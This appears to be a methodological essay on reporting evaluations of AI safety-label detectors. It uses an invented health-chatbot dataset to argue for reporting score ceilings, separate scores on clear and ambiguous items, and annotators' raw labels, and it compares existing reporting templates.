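> The dataset has 12,000 chatbot answers to health questions. An answer is unsafe if it recommends a dangerous dose or discourages someone from seeking care they need. One LLM labelled every answer under version 3 of the codebook, and the release includes its prompt and model version. The test set is a simple random sample of 1,000 answers, set aside before anyone tuned the prompt. Three nurses from a pool of 40 in the UK labelled each test answer without seeing the LLM's label. Their majority vote is the reference label, and 200 answers are unsafe by that vote. The nurses also ticked a box if they considered the opposite label defensible. At least two of the three ticked it for 230 answers, which count as ambiguous and stay in the test set. The detector was trained on the LLM's labels for the other 11,000 answers. Its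 F1 is 0.81 on all test answers, 0.91 on clear ones and 0.73 on ambiguous ones. The highest expected F1 against a majority of three such nurses is 0.88 (0.85 to 0.90), estimated from 20 further ratings on each of 300 randomly chosen test answers. The detector's overall F1 is 0.07 lower (0.02 to 0.12). The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, which account for the choice of answers but not the choice of nurses.

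Two tables would go with it. The first gives the scores:

| Test answers | Number | Labelled unsafe | F1 (95% interval) | Ceiling | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 0.81 (0.77 to 0.85) | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Clear | 770 | 85 | 0.91 (0.87 to 0.96) | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Ambiguous | 230 | 115 | 0.73 (0.67 to 0.80) | 0.78 | 0.05 |

The second compares the LLM with the nurses. No answer in the example breaks both rules, so the counts for the two rules add up to the last row:

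| | Both flag it | Only the LLM | Only the nurses | Neither | Kappa: LLM and majority | Kappa: nurse and nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous dose | 98 | 10 | 12 | 880 | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.93) | 0.81 (0.76 to 0.85) |
| Discourages care | 67 | 40 | 23 | 870 | 0.65 (0.56 to 0.73) | 0.64 (0.58 to 0.71) |
| Unsafe overall | 165 | 50 | 35 | 750 | 0.74 (0.69 to 0.79) | 0.70 (0.65 to 0.74) |

Reporting only the F1 of 0.81 and kappa of 0.7 would describe this dataset accurately but leave out most of what matters. The nurses agree much more about doses than about discouraging care. The LLM flags 107 answers for discouraging care and the nurses flag 90, so a detector trained on the LLM's labels will probably flag too many as well.

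The bare line also omits the kind of label the detector had to match. On these answers, the F1 ceiling is 0.83 against a single nurse's label, 0.88 against a majority of three and 1.00 against the LLM's fixed labels. A score of 0.81 could therefore be close to the ceiling or well below it.

The full report also lets a reader estimate how many of the detector's mistakes better training could fix. The detector and the reference labels differ on 76 answers. Even the best possible detector would differ from the labels on about 50, all of them ambiguous. That leaves about 26 mistakes that better training could fix. Fifteen of these are on clear answers, and a developer should start with those.

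### What existing templates ask for

Several researchers have proposed standards for reporting evaluations. The four compared here cover different parts of the problem, and none includes a score ceiling.

Fiedler gives a seven-item checklist for studies that use an LLM judge. It covers what researchers are estimating, whether they corrected the judge's raw labels, and whether they treated scoring one model and comparing two as separate tasks. Fiedler also asks them to report how many human labels they used, whether they applied the same error rates to every model, and which sources of random variation their confidence intervals cover, such as the choice of test items or differences between runs of the judge. The last item is the judge's sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J, plus the difference in J when comparing two models. In the example, the counts in the last row give a sensitivity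 of 82.5%, a specificity of 94% and a J of 0.76.

Under the last item, researchers should weaken their claims when these figures are poor, and should not pick the correction that gives the most favourable estimate. This advice applies equally to ceilings. But the checklist treats human labels as correct, so a study could follow all seven items with labels from one careless annotator, and readers would not know whether a second person would have agreed.

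The Judge Card from Weng and colleagues covers the LLM's consistency. It lists the model version, the audit date, the number of repeated runs, whether the team enforced an output format, and the rule for extracting a verdict from the LLM's answer. That rule belongs on the card because Gemini 3 Flash's flip rate depended heavily on how the team counted unreadable answers. The card also gives a Policy Invariance Score, which is 1 for a perfectly consistent judge and can't fall below 0:

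score = 1 − S × (0.4 × excess flip rate + 0.3 × share of flips in the wrong direction + 0.3 × share of unreasonable flips)

S is a scaling constant. A verdict moves in the wrong direction if it becomes stricter when the policy becomes more lenient. Unreasonable flips are changes of verdict on clear items after an equivalent rewording. The four small judges scored between 0.03 and 0.70.

The separate measures on the card are more informative than the combined score, because the formula in practice gives most weight to the weakest of its three measures. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the excess flip rate of 3.5% contributes 0.014 to the sum in brackets, while the 43% share of unreasonable flips contributes 0.129. Almost no flips went in the wrong direction, so the third measure adds almost nothing. About 90% of the penalty therefore comes from the share of unreasonable flips, which would be around 40%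 for a judge whose flips were completely random.

Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, address a different weakness: a model may predict the labels without recognising the danger. Their Benchmark Card is for tests that give a model an image and a request and label the situation safe or unsafe. Two of its seven fields measure how well the image file alone and the request alone predict the label. The others cover:

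- any property of the files that gives the label away
- how much a model's scores depend on the particular situation
- how many models rank dangerous scenes correctly but label them wrongly
- how well a threshold set without labels works when unsafe scenes are rare
- whether a corrected subset exists

They filled in the card for six benchmarks. One of these is MSSBench, where the unsafe images in the chat part tend to be larger. A rule that calls an image unsafe if its longer side exceeds 640 pixels is right 82.3% of the time, which matches or beats six of the seven commercial models they tested. On a corrected subset of 88 pairs, the rule does no better than chance, while Claude Opus 5.5 is right 92% of the time. Agreement figures can't reveal this kind of shortcut, because the labels can correlate with image size even when annotators label every picture correctly.

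The card also distinguishes a badly placed threshold from a failure to detect danger. In one pair of scenes, a user asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains, either from above a rail yard or while standing on the track. Qwen3.5-2B assigns "unsafe" a probability of 8.5% for the first scene and 26.9% for the second. It ranks them correctly but labels both safe because neither probability reaches 50%. A detector with this problem can score far below its F1 ceiling even though moving one threshold would fix many of its mistakes, so AUROC is worth reporting alongside F1. However, the card treats the benchmark's labels as correct and has no field for who the annotators were or how well they agreed.

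Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* gives the most guidance on human checks. It accompanies a $5 million grant programme for research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. Anthropic asks teams to compare LLM graders with human experts, report the agreement, read some transcripts by hand, and consider grading with a different LLM from the ones they are testing. One common fault it lists is failing to measure or share how well human reviewers agree with each other. As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 100 items for complex conversations and 1,000 for single exchanges.

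The guide also advises teams to avoid ambiguous prompts, which "don't cleanly map to a defined harm". This makes sense when a prompt is badly written. But it's often unclear whether a real user is tired or in crisis, and a test without such cases would overstate how well a model handles them. The guide seems to allow for this elsewhere, since it recommends involving experts particularly in cases on the border between pass and fail. Teams would meet both aims by keeping such prompts, marking them as ambiguous and scoring them separately.

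| What a reader needs | Judge Card | Benchmark Card | Fiedler's checklist | Wellbeing guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM's agreement with people | No, but meant to accompany an accuracy figure | No | Yes, as sensitivity and specificity | Yes |
| People's agreement with each other | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ambiguous items | Separates flips on clear and ambiguous items | No | No | Advises avoiding them |
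| Effect of rewording the policy | Yes | No | No | Advises avoiding small prompt changes |
| Shortcuts to the label | No | Yes | No | Advises avoiding scoring artifacts |
| Score ceiling | No | No | No | No |

A team could combine the first three rows with little extra work, since most of the figures come from labels and runs it already has. Only the ceiling row usually requires new human ratings.

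### Keeping the raw labels

A team that keeps each annotator's individual labels can calculate all of these figures later, but it can't recover the labels from a published kappa. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a team loses the individual labels. The study tested whether a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations) that recognises harmful requests also predicts harmful responses. LLM judges and guard models labelled the responses.

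The study's sycophancy labels badly needed a human check, because two general-purpose LLMs agreed with each other fairly well (kappa 0.80) but Llama Guard's agreement with them was only 0.24 and 0.28. The team's submitted draft reported human agreement on these responses, but the team later couldn't find the completed label sheets. It removed the figures and stated that it had no completed human validation. There is also no remaining record of the annotators' expertise, recruitment or pay.

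Li and colleagues were right to withdraw the result, and they are unusually open about it. But losing the sheets left them without independent evidence about which judge was right, because no one could check whether people agreed with Llama Guard or with the other two judges.

In the surviving answer key for the human check, the judges labelled only two of the 200 responses unsafe, so a single agreement figure wouldn't have been enough. Suppose a person flags none of the other 198. Kappa with the key is then 1 if they flag both unsafe responses, 0.66 if they flag one and 0 if they flag neither, although raw agreement is at least 99% in all three cases. A reader who saw only "kappa = 0.66" wouldn't know that it depended on one response.

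A useful release has one row for each label, with an item number, an annotator code, the label, whether the annotator considered another label defensible, and the codebook version. For an LLM's labels, it should also include the model version, prompt and run number. The file should keep the labels from before any discussion alongside the final ones. If the conversations are private, a team can publish the labels without the text, which is enough to recalculate agreement and estimate an accuracy ceiling. Annotators may also need protection, because a detailed description of a small group can identify its members.

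### Objections to reporting a ceiling

Reporting a score ceiling can make a weak detector look good. "Within 0.07 of the maximum" sounds better than "F1 = 0.81", so a team might stop improving a filter that still makes obvious mistakes. In the invented dataset, the detector misses 7 of the 85 clearly unsafe answers. Another detector could miss 21 of them and wrongly flag one clearly safe answer, yet have the same F1 and be equally far from the ceiling if it did as well as possible on the ambiguous answers.

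Reporting the score on clear items as well solves this problem, because ambiguity can't explain errors on those items. The second detector's F1 on clear answers would be 0.85, compared with 0.91 for the first. A team should also decide which items are ambiguous before it sees the detector's results. Otherwise it could classify items the detector got wrong as ambiguous, which would raise the score on clear items.

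The ceiling is only an estimate, and sometimes a poor one, as Inoshita's widely differing figures for GoEmotions show. Reporting an interval partly addresses this. In the example, the distance to the ceiling is between 0.02 and 0.12, so the detector can probably improve somewhat, but it almost certainly can't reach an F1 of 0.95 on the same labels. If the interval included zero, the data wouldn't show whether the detector could improve. Where two reasonable methods give very different ceilings, the paper should report both.

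Cost is a more practical objection. The example needs 6,000 extra ratings. They would cost about $500 at the 8.3 cents per label that Hakimi and colleagues paid for short comments. If experts on $30 an hour spent five minutes on each rating, they would cost $15,000, which many teams can't afford.

Alternatively, the existing annotators can mark the items for which they would defend either label. This takes little extra time, and papers can then report separate scores for clear and ambiguous items, even without a ceiling. Two human labels per item also give a range for the accuracy ceiling. In the example, two nurses agree on about 90% of answers, so the highest accuracy any detector could reach against one nurse's labels is between 90% and 95%. The range ignores sampling error and doesn't apply to F1, but it may be enough to show that a target of 98% is unrealistic.

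The most serious objection is probably that a ceiling may keep a bad codebook in use. Once a benchmark's maximum score is published, developers may treat it as a fact about the behaviour, when it partly reflects vague instructions like those Nakamura and colleagues rewrote.

A ceiling applies only to one version of the codebook, so a report should always name that version. If the ceiling is low, a breakdown of the ambiguous answers by category can show which rule to rewrite. In the example, 140 of the 230 ambiguous answers concern discouraging care. If a clearer rule settled half of those, split evenly between safe and unsafe, the F1 ceiling would rise from 0.88 to 0.91. The team would then have to relabel the affected answers and recalculate the detector's score, because the old score and the new ceiling would be based on different labels.

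### When to leave the ceiling out

A badly estimated ceiling can do more harm than reporting none, because readers may conclude that a detector can't improve when it can, or blame the detector for disagreement among people. Teams should leave the ceiling out if they have only one to three ratings per item and no way to correct the upward bias in the estimate. The same applies if the people who rated the items differ from those whose labels the detector has to match, or saw less of each item.

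When a behaviour is rare, such as two unsafe responses in 200, no method can estimate an F1 ceiling precisely enough to be useful, however many people rate each response. The team would first have to find more unsafe examples.

A ceiling also adds nothing when the reference labels come from an LLM that always gives an item the same label. In that case, it is useful to report how well the LLM's labels match people's in each category.

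In all these cases, a team can still publish the individual labels, the agreement figures and the scores on clear and ambiguous items, and state that it has too little information to estimate a ceiling. Someone else can later add ratings and estimate the ceiling without starting again.
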